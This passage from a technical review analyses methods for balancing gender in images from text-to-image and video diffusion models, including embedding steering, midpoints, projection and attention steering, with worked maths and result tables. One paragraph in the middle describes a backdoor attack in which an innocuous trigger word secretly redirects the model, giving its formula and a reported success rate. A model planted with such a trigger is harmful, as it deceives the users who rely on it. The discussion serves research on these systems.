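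The calculation does not explain why a direction from a single occupation worked so badly. At a strength of 1.25, a unit vector whose cosine with the common direction is 0.84 moves the embedding about 1.05 units along that direction. The ten-occupation direction turned carpenters female at a strength of only about 0.75. A direction from mechanics should therefore have worked on most carpenters, if the test used a similar strength and the pooled embeddings in FLUX.1-dev are as consistent across occupations as the offsets in Stable Diffusion 2.1.

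That second condition is uncertain, because Lee and Kim's offsets change token vectors and were chosen to reproduce the effect of a gendered prompt inside the image network. The pooled differences for mechanics and carpenters could be less consistent. The part of the direction specific to mechanics could also strongly affect the image network, even if it is small. Measuring the cosine between the mechanic-only direction and the ten-occupation one would test the geometric explanation without generating any images.

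#### Size or balance?

The test changes both the size and the gender balance of the source group. Both single-occupation sources have a strong gender stereotype, while the group of four includes occupations with opposite stereotypes. Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön also report near parity for a balanced group of two, which suggests that balance may matter more than size. They don't report results for four male-dominated occupations, or for a single occupation that the model draws with a nearly even gender split. Either result would help separate the effect of size from the effect of balance.

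A balanced group may not always be necessary. Using a different method, Lee and Kim got their least distorted images by averaging offsets from only three male-dominated occupations (CEO, firefighter and driver). Their method changes the vector of the occupation word itself, so the same might not hold for a pooled embedding.

### Starting from the group average

With a steering strength of 1 and an unscaled direction, steering an ordinary prompt gives

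Nₖ + (F̄ − N̄) = F̄ + (Nₖ − N̄)

The steered prompt embedding is the average female embedding, F̄, plus the occupation's residual. Adding the direction to the average neutral embedding, N̄, gives F̄ without a residual. The residual therefore preserves the occupation when a researcher adds the direction to a prompt, although it would contaminate a direction estimated from one occupation.

In the two-occupation example, steering the nurse gives (1.7, 1) and steering the mechanic gives (0.3, −1). Starting from the group average gives (1, 0), which is fully female but neither a nurse nor a mechanic.

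As more occupations are averaged, the result keeps less of what is specific to each one. If each embedding consists of a part common to all ten occupations and a part specific to one, the average contains the whole common part but only a tenth of each specific part. The specific parts point in different directions, so they partly cancel, and the average is shorter than the original vectors.

For ten vectors of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.8 between every pair, the squared length of the average is

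(10 · 1 + 90 · 0.8) / 100 = 0.82

The 10 comes from multiplying each vector by itself, and the 90 counts the products between different vectors. The average's squared length is 0.82, so its length is about 0.91. The common part contributes 0.80 of the squared length, and the specific parts together contribute only 0.02, compared with 0.20 in an individual embedding.

Multiplying the average by 1.10 would restore the original length but not the information about occupation lost in averaging. FLUX.1-dev combines the pooled embedding with vectors for the time step and the guidance scale, so a shorter embedding may have less influence on the result. Steering would also have slightly more effect relative to the starting vector, because adding a vector of fixed length changes the direction of a shorter vector more.

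#### What the image network would receive

The effect on the image would depend on the model. Stable Diffusion 1.x and 2.x receive the prompt only as token vectors, so replacing them with a group average would weaken the model's only description of the occupation. Averaging the token vectors position by position would also mix unrelated words, as subtracting them does.

In FLUX.1-dev, a researcher could replace only the pooled CLIP embedding with the group average and leave the T5 token vectors unchanged. For a nurse prompt, the T5 vectors would still describe a nurse, so the picture might show one even though the pooled embedding no longer described one. This could make steering more even across occupations. In the two-occupation example, ordinary steering moves the nurse prompt to a gender coordinate of 1.7 but the mechanic prompt to only 0.3. Starting from the group average, both pooled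 embeddings would end at 1.

Averaging could help even out the steering strength that different occupations need, since nurses needed about twice as much as carpenters to change gender. If the difference comes from the gender lean of their pooled embeddings, starting both from the same averaged embedding should bring the two strengths closer together. If it comes from the T5 vectors or from what the image network learned about each occupation, the strengths would remain different. Pairing a general pooled embedding with specific token vectors could also lower image quality, because the network would rarely have seen that combination in training.

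#### No direct test, but a related experiment

No published experiment appears to add a gender direction to a group-averaged neutral embedding, so the argument for doing so is based on the algebra. The closest evidence comes from Vice and colleagues, who worked with averages of caption embeddings in Stable Diffusion. One of their methods can replace a prompt's embedding with the average for a group of captions, but they did not start from an average of neutral occupations.

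In their ordinary steering method, Vice and colleagues average the embeddings of two groups of captions, such as captions about dogs and captions about cats, and add a multiple of the difference between the averages to the prompt's embedding. The prompt keeps its residual, including scene details unrelated to dogs or cats. The captions in the two groups need not match, so the direction can also reflect differences in where people photograph dogs and cats.

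They use a different formula for a backdoor attack, in which an innocuous word such as "photo" or "image" secretly changes what the model draws. This formula moves the prompt's embedding towards the average for the target class:

new embedding = prompt embedding + S · (target average − prompt embedding)

At S = 1, the target average completely replaces the prompt's own embedding. At S = 0.5, half of the prompt's embedding remains. Vice and colleagues report success rates of up to 100% for the attack, which suggests that moving most or all of the way to an averaged embedding can still produce a recognisable subject.

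This result does not carry over directly to a group of occupations. Averaging captions about cats keeps the cat, which they all share, and dilutes details such as sofas and gardens. Neutral prompts about ten occupations share a person and a style of photograph, so averaging them dilutes the occupation that the user asked for.

A researcher could instead average different prompts about one occupation. Zhong and colleagues use sets of prompts that keep the occupation fixed and vary the activity, such as working in an office or writing a report. Averaging such a set would keep the occupation and dilute the activity. It would also keep any gender association that all the prompts share, as several neutral descriptions of a nurse might. But averaging an occupation's male and female embeddings could preserve the occupation while cancelling the gender difference.

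## Does averaging male and female embeddings give a balanced population?

The gendered midpoint is the mean of the male and female prompt embeddings for one occupation. Pictures generated from it need not be half men and half women, even though it keeps what the two prompts share, including the occupation, and favours neither gender. The midpoint is a single condition with its own population, which can include more people of one gender or people of ambiguous gender. In the experiments that come closest to testing the midpoint, most of the splits were clearly uneven.

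### Moving to the midpoint is a steering step

Let N, F and M be the neutral, female and male embeddings for one occupation. Then

(F + M)/2 = N + ½ · [(F − N) + (M − N)]

The bracket contains the occupation's own female and male directions, so moving a neutral prompt to the midpoint means adding half of each. These halves cancel only if the directions are exact opposites. Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön found that their averaged male and female directions were positively correlated, so the halves don't cancel in their models.

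In the two-occupation example from the previous section, the neutral nurse embedding has a gender coordinate of 0.6 and the neutral mechanic embedding has one of −0.8. The gendered embeddings are at 1 and −1, so both midpoints are at 0, and the step from neutral to midpoint is −0.6 for the nurse and +0.8 for the mechanic.

Averaged directions can't make these two corrections. In the example, the average female direction is 1.1 and the average male direction is −0.9, so half their sum is 0.1. Adding it would move both occupations slightly towards female. To reach an occupation's midpoint, a researcher needs the gendered prompts for that occupation.

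### How close is the midpoint to the neutral prompt?

For each of 12 occupations, Kuchlous and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the neutral CLIP embedding and the male embedding, the female embedding, and the average of the two. The table gives the results.

| Occupation | Male | Female | Gendered midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighter | 0.971 | 0.919 | 0.959 |
| Chemist | 0.962 | 0.923 | 0.955 |
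| Chef | 0.954 | 0.918 | 0.950 |
| Architect | 0.957 | 0.924 | 0.955 |
| Biologist | 0.978 | 0.949 | 0.972 |
| Professor | 0.968 | 0.950 | 0.966 |
| Doctor | 0.962 | 0.947 | 0.965 |
| Teacher | 0.962 | 0.947 | 0.963 |
| Librarian | 0.962 | 0.951 | 0.969 |
| Hairdresser | 0.951 | 0.958 | 0.967 |
| Receptionist | 0.954 | 0.962 | 0.970 |
| Nurse | 0.951 | 0.973 | 0.974 |

For the last six occupations, the neutral embedding is more similar to the midpoint than to either gendered embedding. That might suggest that "nurse" already lies between "male nurse" and "female nurse", but averaging raises the cosine by itself. For embeddings of length 1,

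cos(N, midpoint) = [cos(N, F) + cos(N, M)] / (2 · length of the midpoint)

Like the group average, the midpoint is shorter than the vectors it averages. For nurses, the two cosines average 0.962. Dividing that by the midpoint's length, about 0.988, gives the midpoint's cosine, 0.974.

By the same figures, "nurse" is about 0.23 from both "female nurse" and the midpoint of its male and female versions, while each gendered embedding is only about 0.16 from that midpoint. For firefighters, the neutral embedding is 0.28 from the midpoint and the gendered ones are 0.17 from it. The neutral embedding is therefore well off the line between the gendered ones, and replacing "nurse" with the midpoint changes the embedding about as much as adding the word "female" does.

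Kuchlous and colleagues' theorem guarantees a skew only when an embedding is extremely close to one gender. A midpoint equally distant from both doesn't meet that condition, but the theorem doesn't show that it will produce equal numbers of men and women.

### Why one condition need not produce half men and half women

At every step, a diffusion network in effect estimates a score, the direction in which a small change to the current noisy image would most increase its log-probability. The estimated noise is this score multiplied by a negative number that depends on the noise level.

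Suppose that p_F(x) and p_M(x) are the probability densities of a noisy image x under the female and male prompts, and that s_F(x) and s_M(x) are the corresponding scores. Dennehy, Muthukumar and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion models recover accurate mixture weights despite score function insensitivity*, give a formula for the score of a mixture. For equal numbers of men and women, it becomes

mixture score = w_F(x) · s_F(x) + w_M(x) · s_M(x)

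where w_F(x) = p_F(x) / (p_F(x) + p_M(x)) and w_M(x) = 1 − w_F(x).

The weight w_F is the probability that the current noisy image belongs to the female population. Adding noise doesn't change the proportions of the mixture, so the formula holds at every noise level. Once an image starts to look like a woman, w_F approaches 1 and the male score stops affecting the image.

A network that responded linearly to its prompt embedding would instead return ½ · s_F + ½ · s_M at the midpoint for every image, however male or female the image already looked. Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* that this average is the score of the geometric mean of the two densities, √(p_F · p_M), rescaled to a total probability of 1. The geometric mean is high only where both densities are reasonably high.

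#### An example with two bell curves

Let a single number x describe how female or male a picture looks. It follows a Gaussian with mean 2 in the female population and −2 in the male population, with a variance of 1 in both. The scores are then 2 − x and −2 − x, respectively.

At x = 1, the picture looks fairly female, and w_F is 0.98. The mixture score of about +0.93 pushes the picture further towards 2, while the equal-weight score of −1 pushes it back towards 0.

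The mixture has two peaks, very near −2 and 2, and only 16% of its population is within 1 unit of 0. The geometric mean has a single peak at 0, with 68% of its population in that range. If real models behaved like the geometric mean, most people generated from the midpoint would look ambiguous in gender.

Equal weights can also produce a skew, because the gender whose pictures vary less has more influence on the result. If the male population had a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, the geometric mean would peak at 1.2, and about 83% of it would be on the female side of 0.

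The first example is exact because the two curves have the same width. In general, averaging scores at every noise level only approximates the geometric mean of the finished populations, as Razafindralambo and colleagues prove with Gaussians of different widths.

#### What happens when researchers average scores

Razafindralambo and colleagues also compared the two approaches using separate image models. They trained five models on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, leaving two classes out of each model's training data. They measured the results with Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of generated images with those of real photographs; lower is better. Averaging the five models' scores at every step gave 7.13, while picking one model at random for each picture gave 5.86. They suggest that averaging concentrates on what all the models have in common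 and discards classes that only some of them cover.

*Training Data Protection with Compositional Diffusion Models* (2023) also combines models trained on separate parts of a dataset. It weights the models with a classifier and warns that plain averaging may produce an incorrect mixture unless the component populations are similar. Pictures of male and female nurses may have similar backgrounds but different faces.

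Choosing a male or female direction at random for each image avoids the problem, because each image is then steered toward one gender from start to finish. The operator should choose only once per image. *Training Data Protection with Compositional Diffusion Models* describes making a new random choice at each step as a way to approximate averaging with less compute.

#### When the proportions are settled

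Dennehy and colleagues show that a diffusion model can learn a mixture's proportions from intermediate noise levels, even when nearly clean images contain little information about them. In the example, a picture at x = 2 is already clearly female, so raising the intended share of women from 50% to 80% changes w_F there only from 0.9997 to 0.9999.

When there is enough noise to move the two centres to −0.5 and 0.5, the same change raises w_F at x = 0.5 from 0.62 to 0.87. The balance between men and women therefore depends mainly on the steps where the image is still noisy enough to become either a man or a woman.

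### Real networks are not linear

The geometric mean describes how a linear network would behave, but real networks differ. *AID* (2024), which studies transitions between two prompts, found that evenly spaced text embeddings don't give evenly spaced images, and that the intermediate images had quite different layouts from those at either end.

Averaging can also cause problems by shortening the embedding. *Manipulating Embeddings of Stable Diffusion Prompts* (2023) reports that Stable Diffusion produces corrupted images when an embedding's length is outside a certain range. Spherical interpolation avoids the shortening by moving along an arc instead of a straight line. The shortening should matter little for the midpoint of "male nurse" and "female nurse", which is only about 1% shorter than those two embeddings. For two embeddings of equal length, the midpoint of the arc points in the same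 direction as the ordinary midpoint and differs only in length.

Theory can't predict the population, so researchers have to generate images and count. Kuchlous and colleagues calculated midpoints but report no images made from them. The sweep by Vice and colleagues comes closer to this test. At the halfway point between "man" and "woman", 23% of the images showed women. That split is far from even, and it may hide ambiguous people, because a classifier with two labels would have to count them as one gender or the other.

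### FairT2V: adjusting the midpoint for each occupation

FairT2V, Zhong and colleagues' method for generated video, replaces a neutral prompt's embedding with a point near the midpoint between two anchors. The anchors are the embeddings of male and female versions of the prompt, such as "A male nurse is working" and "A female nurse is working".

#### Measuring the lean

Kuchlous and colleagues measure an occupation's lean by subtracting the neutral–female cosine from the neutral–male one. Their figures give 0.052 for firefighters and −0.022 for nurses. They use the absolute values of these differences as weights in their shared gender axis, then calculate an occupation's gender-leaning score as the dot product of its neutral embedding with that axis.

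They then used the open video model Open-Sora to generate 100 videos from neutral prompts for each of four occupations. CEOs and doctors had male-leaning scores and were mostly men in the videos, while nurses and teachers had female-leaning scores and were mostly women. The researchers conclude that the text encoder is the main source of the bias, but a match between the scores and the videos can't establish the cause. Wu and colleagues' similar conclusion has the same problem.

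Whether an occupation leans male or female also depends on how researchers measure it. Teachers lean female in Zhong and colleagues' scores but male in Kuchlous and colleagues' table.

#### Moving the embedding

FairT2V places the new embedding on the arc between the two anchors. Let a be the angle between the neutral embedding and the anchor for the gender it leans towards, and let b be the angle to the other anchor. The position is

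λ = a / (a + b)

where λ = 1 is the anchor for the favoured gender and λ = 0 is the other anchor. If the angles are equal, λ is 0.5, which is the midpoint. If the embedding leans either way, λ is below 0.5, so the method goes past the midpoint to compensate. For Kuchlous and colleagues' firefighters, a is about 14 degrees and b about 23, which gives λ = 0.37. The new embedding would be closer to "female firefighter" than to "male firefighter".

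The formula is unstable when the neutral embedding is nearly balanced. The researcher must label one gender the majority, and the formula changes the sign of λ if the neutral embedding is closer to the minority anchor. A tiny shift can therefore move λ from 0.5 to −0.5, which is beyond the minority anchor. With the cosines in Kuchlous and colleagues' table, this would happen for teachers, because Zhong and colleagues treat women as the majority in that occupation.

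The method uses the new embedding only for the early denoising steps, then switches back to the original. The fraction of steps before the switch is sigmoid(1 − cosine), where the cosine measures the similarity between the old and new embeddings and the sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1. This fraction barely changes between prompts, although the rule is meant to adapt to each one, because the cosines are so close to 1. Any cosine from 0.95 to 1 puts the switch at step 25 or 26 of 50.

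#### The resulting videos

Zhong and colleagues generated 60 videos per occupation and measured imbalance with a divergence score, which is 0 for an even split and 0.216 when every video shows the same gender. The table converts the scores based on human labels into approximate gender splits, with the larger group first. The rival method adds "male person" or "female person" to each prompt at random.

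| Occupation | Unmodified model | Random gender phrase | FairT2V |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEO | 100/0 | 58/42 | 78/22 |
| Doctor | 96/4 | 50/50 | 68/32 |
| Nurse | 99/1 | 61/39 | 71/29 |
| Teacher | 63/37 | 56/44 | 62/38 |

FairT2V greatly reduced the three strong skews, which is evidence that one adjusted embedding can produce both men and women. Adding a random phrase gave a more even split than FairT2V for every occupation, but with 60 videos each, only the difference for CEOs is clearly larger than chance would explain. FairT2V did better on visual quality, scoring 0.449 for CEOs on an automatic measure, compared with 0.292 for the random phrase.

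Like gender entropy, the divergence score doesn't show which gender is in the majority. FairT2V is designed to go past the midpoint, so the 78/22 split for CEOs could mean 78% women. Zhong and colleagues also excluded videos whose gender the labeller marked "unknown". If the adjusted embedding produced ambiguous people, as expected from the geometric mean, they would be missing from these results.

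The choice of encoder also mattered. Adjusting only the CLIP embedding gave an average divergence of 0.025 for CEOs and doctors on an automatic version of the score. Adjusting only T5 gave 0.122, which the researchers interpret as overcorrection. The unmodified model averaged 0.121, so that result alone could equally mean that the edit did nothing. But adjusting both encoders also gave 0.122, so the T5 edit must have counteracted the CLIP edit, which makes a reversed skew the more likely explanation.

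### Averaging predictions instead of embeddings

Chakraborty and colleagues also average the two genders, but their goal is to make women and men look equally engaged in their work when the user specifies the gender. Their method, Early Attribute Marginalization, combines the network's predictions for the two prompts and leaves the embeddings unchanged.

#### The POSE audit

The researchers developed an audit called POSE to measure stereotyped depiction. They generate a man and a woman in the same occupation from the same starting noise, changing only the gender word in the prompt. A vision-language model describes each picture under eight headings, including activity, gaze and objects, without mentioning gender. The researchers group these descriptions into a fixed list of visual concepts, and the model then checks every picture for each concept. They then subtract the differences that appear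 between men and women in portraits with no stated occupation.

The audit covered 20 occupations and four generators. In every generator's images, women were performing a task less often than men and were more often idle or posing. This difference appeared only when the prompt named an occupation, not in plain portraits. Women also looked younger than men in 79 of the 80 combinations of occupation and generator, but this difference was already present in plain portraits.

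Chakraborty and colleagues then used one gender's prompt for the early steps and the other gender's prompt for the rest. FLUX.1-dev kept 81% of the first prompt's layout and showed the second prompt's gender in only half the images. In PixArt-Σ, another open generator, the second gender always appeared. Gender can therefore become fixed early during generation, but how early depends on the model.

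#### How the method works

For the first K steps, Early Attribute Marginalization follows

½ · v(x, man) + ½ · v(x, woman)

where v is the network's prediction for the current noisy image x. After that, it follows only the prompt that the user requested. K is 6 of 28 steps for FLUX.1-dev and 10 of 28 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium.

This is the equal-weight rule from the bell-curve example, and it applies without assuming a linear network because the method averages the predictions themselves. The rule favours layouts that are plausible for both a man and a woman, which is useful here because the later steps then add the requested gender.

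The table shows the gap in posture, activity, gaze, framing and objects, in standard deviations, and how often the method produced the requested gender.

| Generator | Gap before | Gap after | Requested gender shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 0.42 | 0.03 | 95.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 0.61 | 0.02 | 99.9% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.56 | 0.12 | 98.6% |
| PixArt-Σ | 0.83 | 0.14 | 100.0% |

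The extra predictions increased computation by about 20%. Opposite differences can cancel out in the gaps shown in the table. When Chakraborty and colleagues instead added up the absolute size of every occupation-related difference, 28% to 42% of the original total remained. Some of that remainder is noise, because absolute differences never add up to zero in a finite sample.

#### A direct comparison with averaged embeddings

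The same researchers also tried averaging the two text embeddings during the early steps. If the networks were linear in the embedding, this would give the same images as averaging the predictions.

| Early steps follow | FLUX.1-dev, requested gender shown | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, requested gender shown |
|---|---|---|
| One gender, chosen at random | 76.3% | 92.8% |
| Averaged embedding | 84.3% | 95.6% |
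| Averaged predictions | 98.6% | 99.9% |

Both kinds of averaging reduced the depiction gap by about the same amount. On FLUX.1-dev, however, both members of a pair showed the requested gender in only 685 of 1,000 pairs with averaged embeddings, compared with 971 with averaged predictions. The man and woman in each pair share their early steps, so in roughly three pairs out of ten, the averaged embedding had probably fixed the gender before the later prompt could change it.

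This is good evidence that the averaged embedding does not act as a neutral condition in FLUX.1-dev. Chakraborty and colleagues give an example in which a woman became a man, but they don't report how often the averaged embedding produced men and how often it produced women, which would indicate which way it leans.

Averaging the predictions may also leave some people's gender ambiguous. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a second vision-language model labeled the gender unclear in 21% of the pictures of women with the method and 13% without it. For men, the figures were 0.5% and 1%.

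Early Attribute Marginalization also needs a requested gender for its later steps, so it can't balance a neutral prompt by itself. An operator could choose "man" or "woman" at random for each image and then apply the method, which would produce about equal numbers of men and women and depict them more similarly.

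## Is adding a vector better than removing one or steering inside the model?

Adding a direction to a prompt embedding pushes it towards one gender. Researchers have also tried deleting the embedding's gender component, changing only the vector of the occupation word, and altering the image network's activity or output during generation. Some methods delete a gender component and then add a new one.

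### Removing the gender component

For a unit vector v that points along gender, projection replaces an embedding x with

x − (x · v)v

This leaves only the part at right angles to v, which was (4, −3) for both the neutral and gendered embeddings in the earlier worked example.

Projection guarantees that prompts differing only along v have the same embedding and therefore produce the same population of images. The drawback is that a user who asks for a male nurse gets whatever the model draws for "nurse".

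Projection also sets every embedding's coordinate along v to zero, which may not be halfway between the genders. Suppose male prompts have a coordinate of 3 along v and female prompts have a coordinate of 5. Their midpoint is 4, so moving an embedding to 0 puts it beyond the male prompts and makes it more male instead of neutral. Subtracting (x · v − 4)v instead would put every prompt at the midpoint. This kind of offset occurred in Bolukbasi and colleagues' word vectors, where "male" and "female" both lay on the female side of the gender direction.

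#### A calibrated version

DebiasVL, which Chuang and colleagues introduced in 2023, softens the projection. As Wang and Specia (2024) explain in *MoESD*, it starts from pairs of prompts that name the same occupation with different genders, then finds the matrix P that minimises

‖P − P₀‖² + (λ/|S|) · Σ ‖P·zᵢ − P·zⱼ‖²

Here P₀ is the original encoding, zᵢ and zⱼ are the embeddings of a pair, and S is the set of pairs. The first term keeps P close to the original. The second penalises any remaining difference between the two members of a pair, and λ sets how much that matters. The solution has a closed form, so the method needs no training:

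P = P₀ · [I + (λ/|S|) · Σ (zᵢ − zⱼ)(zᵢ − zⱼ)ᵀ]⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix. If every pair differs by the same vector, of length ℓ along v, the matrix in brackets multiplies the part of an embedding along v by 1/(1 + λℓ²) and leaves the rest alone. A very large λ gives the full projection. If the pairs differ in several directions, the matrix shrinks all of them, most strongly those in which the pairs differ most.

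The effect of λ therefore depends on the scale of the embeddings. Wang and Specia took λ = 500 for Stable Diffusion 2.1 and λ = 0.05 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 from the original paper. By Kuchlous and colleagues' figures, "male nurse" and "female nurse" are about 0.31 apart when scaled to length 1. At that distance, λ = 500 would remove 98% of the gender component and λ = 0.05 only 0.5%. With longer embeddings, the same λ would remove more of the gender component.

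#### Objections to projecting prompts

Wang and Specia tested DebiasVL on 153 occupations with 100 images each. They measured how far the male share was from one half, on a scale from 0 (an even split) to 0.5 (one gender only), and averaged this distance over occupations. DebiasVL reduced the average from 0.326 to 0.255 on Stable Diffusion 2.1, but only from 0.281 to 0.279 on version 1.5.

They object that projection can move an embedding somewhere that isn't between the male and female prompts, where it may pick up other biases. In their examples, as λ increased, the original features faded, the faces became more masculine, and some women turned into men. A gender axis whose zero point is on the male side would produce this pattern, but they did not test this. Their evidence is example pictures without counts, and they were proposing a rival method.

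The competing method, MoESD, uses the calibrated projection only to detect whether a prompt leans male or female. It checks whether calibration changes the neutral prompt's similarity to the male version more than its similarity to the female one. This check correctly predicted the majority gender in Stable Diffusion 1.5 images for 79% of occupations, compared with 72% for a plain comparison of cosines. The 79% is somewhat inflated because Wang and Specia chose λ using the same occupations.

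MoESD then blends two small add-ons, one for each gender, into the image network. For a male-leaning prompt, the female add-on gets a weight of 50%, the male one 10% and the original network 40%. The average deviation fell to about 0.14 on both versions of Stable Diffusion. Unlike projection, the add-ons required training on 1,530 generated portraits.

#### What removal can promise

Projection can make "male nurse" and "female nurse" indistinguishable to the image network, but it does not determine which gender the network draws from their shared embedding. That embedding still describes a nurse, and if most nurses in the training images were women, the network may still draw women. As with the gendered midpoint, the images generated from this one embedding could be balanced between genders or entirely one gender.

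A balanced total can hide large gender imbalances within occupations. *EquiSteer* (Gaintseva, Achara and colleagues, 2026) tested FairImagen, a more recent projection method, on SDXL. Across all images, the gender split was about 10 percentage points from even, but the average gap was 37 points when each occupation was measured separately. Male-dominated and female-dominated occupations had largely cancelled out in the total.

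Projection can also delete content that the user wanted. In *Negation without Confusion*, Park, Singh and colleagues (2026) describe this problem for prompts such as "a bakery with no bread". Bakeries and bread are so closely associated that projecting out the bread can also remove the look of the bakery. They reduce the damage by combining two projections, one that keeps the wanted content and one that removes the unwanted content, applied in both orders. They did not test gender, but wherever "nurse" and "female" share a direction, deleting it would also remove some of the "nurse" content.

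### Fitting an offset to one word

DebFilter, Lee and Kim's method for Stable Diffusion 2.1, also adds a vector to the prompt embedding. Unlike simple addition, it changes only the occupation word's token vector and chooses the offset based on how the image network responds.

In cross-attention, each image position receives a weighted average of the tokens' value vectors. The offset comes from five steps.

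1. Run a neutral prompt, such as "a person who works as a doctor", and a version that states the other gender. Record the cross-attention outputs for both.
2. Keep the neutral prompt's attention weights and all its other value vectors fixed. Find the value vector for "doctor" that brings the neutral output closest to the gendered one, by least squares over all image positions.
3. Repeat this for every attention head in the network's 16 cross-attention layers. Each head computes its value vectors from the same token vector with its own matrix, so a second least-squares fit finds the one token vector that best reproduces all the required values.
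4. Average the result over the first two denoising steps, when the image's coarse structure forms, and subtract the original token vector. The difference is the offset for that occupation.
5. Average the offsets for several occupations.

A small example shows how step 2 weighs the image positions. Suppose one position gives "doctor" a weight of 0.5 and needs a contribution of 2.0 from it, while another gives it a weight of 0.25 and needs 0.5. Separately, they would require values of 4 and 2. The least-squares answer is

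(0.5 × 2.0 + 0.25 × 0.5) / (0.5² + 0.25²) = 3.6

which is closer to the requirement of the position that attends more to "doctor".

Lee and Kim compared averages of two to six source occupations and chose three (CEO, firefighter and driver) because three changed the pictures least in perceptual distance. Perceptual distance doesn't measure gender balance, and a weaker offset would also score well on it. Other sets of three occupations gave similar pictures.

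#### Results by occupation

The operator chooses what proportion of images to alter. In the main test, Lee and Kim used 120 images per occupation and altered half of them. They score deviation from an even split on a scale of 0 to 1, which is twice as wide as Wang and Specia's.

| Occupation | Deviation before | Deviation after |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 0.883 | 0.050 |
| Nurse | 0.950 | 0.050 |
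| Doctor | 0.617 | 0.250 |
| Hairdresser | 0.317 | 0.417 |
| Auditor | 0.033 | 0.500 |
| Housekeeper | 0.950 | 0.950 |

The method worked very well for engineers and nurses. The poor results have at least two causes, and one of them is simple arithmetic. If F is the original female share and the operator steers a fraction p of the images towards female, a perfect offset gives a female share of

F + p · (1 − F)

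Altering half the images balances the genders only when F is close to zero. About 19% of the doctors were initially women, and 53% of the men became women, so the final set was about 62% women. The remaining deviation of 0.250 is an overshoot, which altering about 38% of the images would have avoided. Auditors started almost even, so altering half of them should give roughly a 75/25 split and a deviation of 0.5, which is what happened. An operator can prevent the overshoot by measuring the default first, as Lee and Kim suggest.

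Overshoot may also have affected hairdressers, but the published figures for them are inconsistent. If 66% were women at first and 38% of those women became men, as reported, the deviation should have fallen to about 0.18.

The other cause is an offset that barely works. Housekeepers didn't change, and secretaries improved only from 1.000 to 0.867. Geologists, whom the model draws as men, went from 0.950 to 0.883.

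Some individual results are also unreliable. Lee and Kim give the final deviation for dentists as 0.017 in one table and 0.367 in another. Their worked example for surgeons starts with 107 men out of 120, a deviation of 0.783, but their full results list 0.433.

#### Reversing the sign and presetting the proportion

The offset for turning men into women also works in reverse. Lee and Kim balanced the nurses by subtracting it from the embeddings of female-dominated occupations. Reversal is exact if the offset is the difference between female and male embeddings. An offset measured from neutral prompts also contains whatever the male and female words both add, and subtracting it would remove that too. The choice of source occupations may have reduced this problem, because the offset is close to a male-to-female difference if the neutral prompts for CEOs, firefighters and drivers already act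 much like their male versions. Reversal is not dependable for every occupation, as the results for housekeepers and secretaries show.

Presetting the proportion of images to alter controls the gender ratio fairly precisely when the default is strongly male. When Lee and Kim altered two-thirds of the images for each of ten occupations, the female share ranged from 61% for CEOs to 67%. They attribute such deviations to defaults that aren't entirely male, but women who were already present would push the share above 67%, so the offset must have failed on some of the CEOs.

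#### Changing the word before the encoder

EmbEdit (He, Zhang and Zhao, 2025, *Minimal, Local, and Robust*) intervenes earlier, adjusting the vector that represents a word when it enters the text encoder. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, it changes 768 numbers per word and nothing else in the model. It optimises the vector to minimise the total squared distance between the encoder's output h for the occupation and its outputs F and M for the female and male versions.

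They describe this as equalising the distances, but the formula has another meaning:

‖h − F‖² + ‖h − M‖² = 2 · ‖h − (F + M)/2‖² + ½ · ‖F − M‖²

The last term is constant, so the optimisation pulls h towards the gendered midpoint. EmbEdit is therefore a partial test of whether a midpoint gives a balanced population, and it did better than the theory of averaged scores would suggest. With 144 images per occupation, the female share went from 6% to 40% for CEOs, from 3% to 56% for farmers and from 97% to 44% for housekeepers. Across six occupations, the mean deviation fell from 0.598 to 0.121 on a 0-to-1 scale. Adding "male" or "female" to the prompt at random gave a slightly lower deviation of 0.097.

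The embedding may not have reached the midpoint, because one input vector gives limited control over the encoder's output and the algorithm stops before the distance reaches zero. The classifier also had only two labels, so it could not label anyone's gender as ambiguous. The experiment still shows that altering one embedding can produce nearly equal numbers of men and women in several occupations.

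Changing a word's meaning in the model affects every prompt that contains the word. He et al. found that changing "ice cream" to mean strawberry ice cream also turned a bucket of ice red. Balancing the gender of "flight attendant" this way could similarly affect other prompts about flights.

### Steering the cross-attention output

EquiSteer changes the outputs of the cross-attention layers, using a separate vector for each layer and denoising step, and leaves the prompt embedding unchanged. Gaintseva and colleagues estimate the vectors from 126 pairs of prompts, which combine nine pairs of phrases, such as "a man" and "a woman" or "two men" and "two women", with 14 contexts, such as "on a beach" or "playing guitar". None of the prompts mentions an occupation, so the vectors can't contain anything specific to nurses or mechanics.

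#### A gate, then clearing, then adding

A gate first checks whether the prompt already states a gender. At one chosen layer during the first denoising step, the program takes the dot product of each image position's cross-attention output with the male and female vectors. It compares the highest value for each gender with a threshold halfway between the typical values for prompts that do and don't state that gender. If either value is above its threshold, the model generates the image as usual.

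If the gate finds no stated gender, the program picks male or female at random. It projects the existing gender component out of the cross-attention output, then adds the chosen vector at the strength typical of prompts that state that gender. Finally, it rescales the output to its original length.

Removing the existing gender component before adding a new one makes the result independent of the starting point. Suppose the output for a mechanic is at −3 on a gender axis, where negative means male, and prompts that say "female" typically reach 4. Adding 4 would bring the output only to 1, but removing the −3 first would bring it to 4. This addresses a problem with simple addition, where a single fixed strength doesn't work because different occupations need different strengths.

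#### Results by model

Gaintseva and colleagues generated 1,000 images for each of eight occupations and measured the average distance from an even gender split on a scale from 0 to 0.5. For comparison, they tested weak guidance, a 2025 method by Kim and colleagues that injects gendered embeddings into the text condition.

| Model | Unmodified | Weak guidance | EquiSteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.403 | 0.167 | 0.051 |
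| SDXL | 0.381 | 0.242 | 0.075 |
| SANA | 0.473 | Not tested | 0.097 |

A gap of 0.051 corresponds to an average split of about 45/55. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the share of men among nurses rose from 0.7% to 43%, and the share of women among technicians from 0.7% to 38%.

EquiSteer also worked with other prompt wordings, although less consistently. On SDXL, its gap was 0.120 with long descriptive prompts. On the FairImagen test prompts, which ask for a photo of a face, its average gap per occupation was 0.173 to 0.180. This was more than twice its gap on the standard SDXL prompts but less than half of FairImagen's gap.

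#### Which part does the work?

An ablation on Stable Diffusion 1.5 added the components one at a time.

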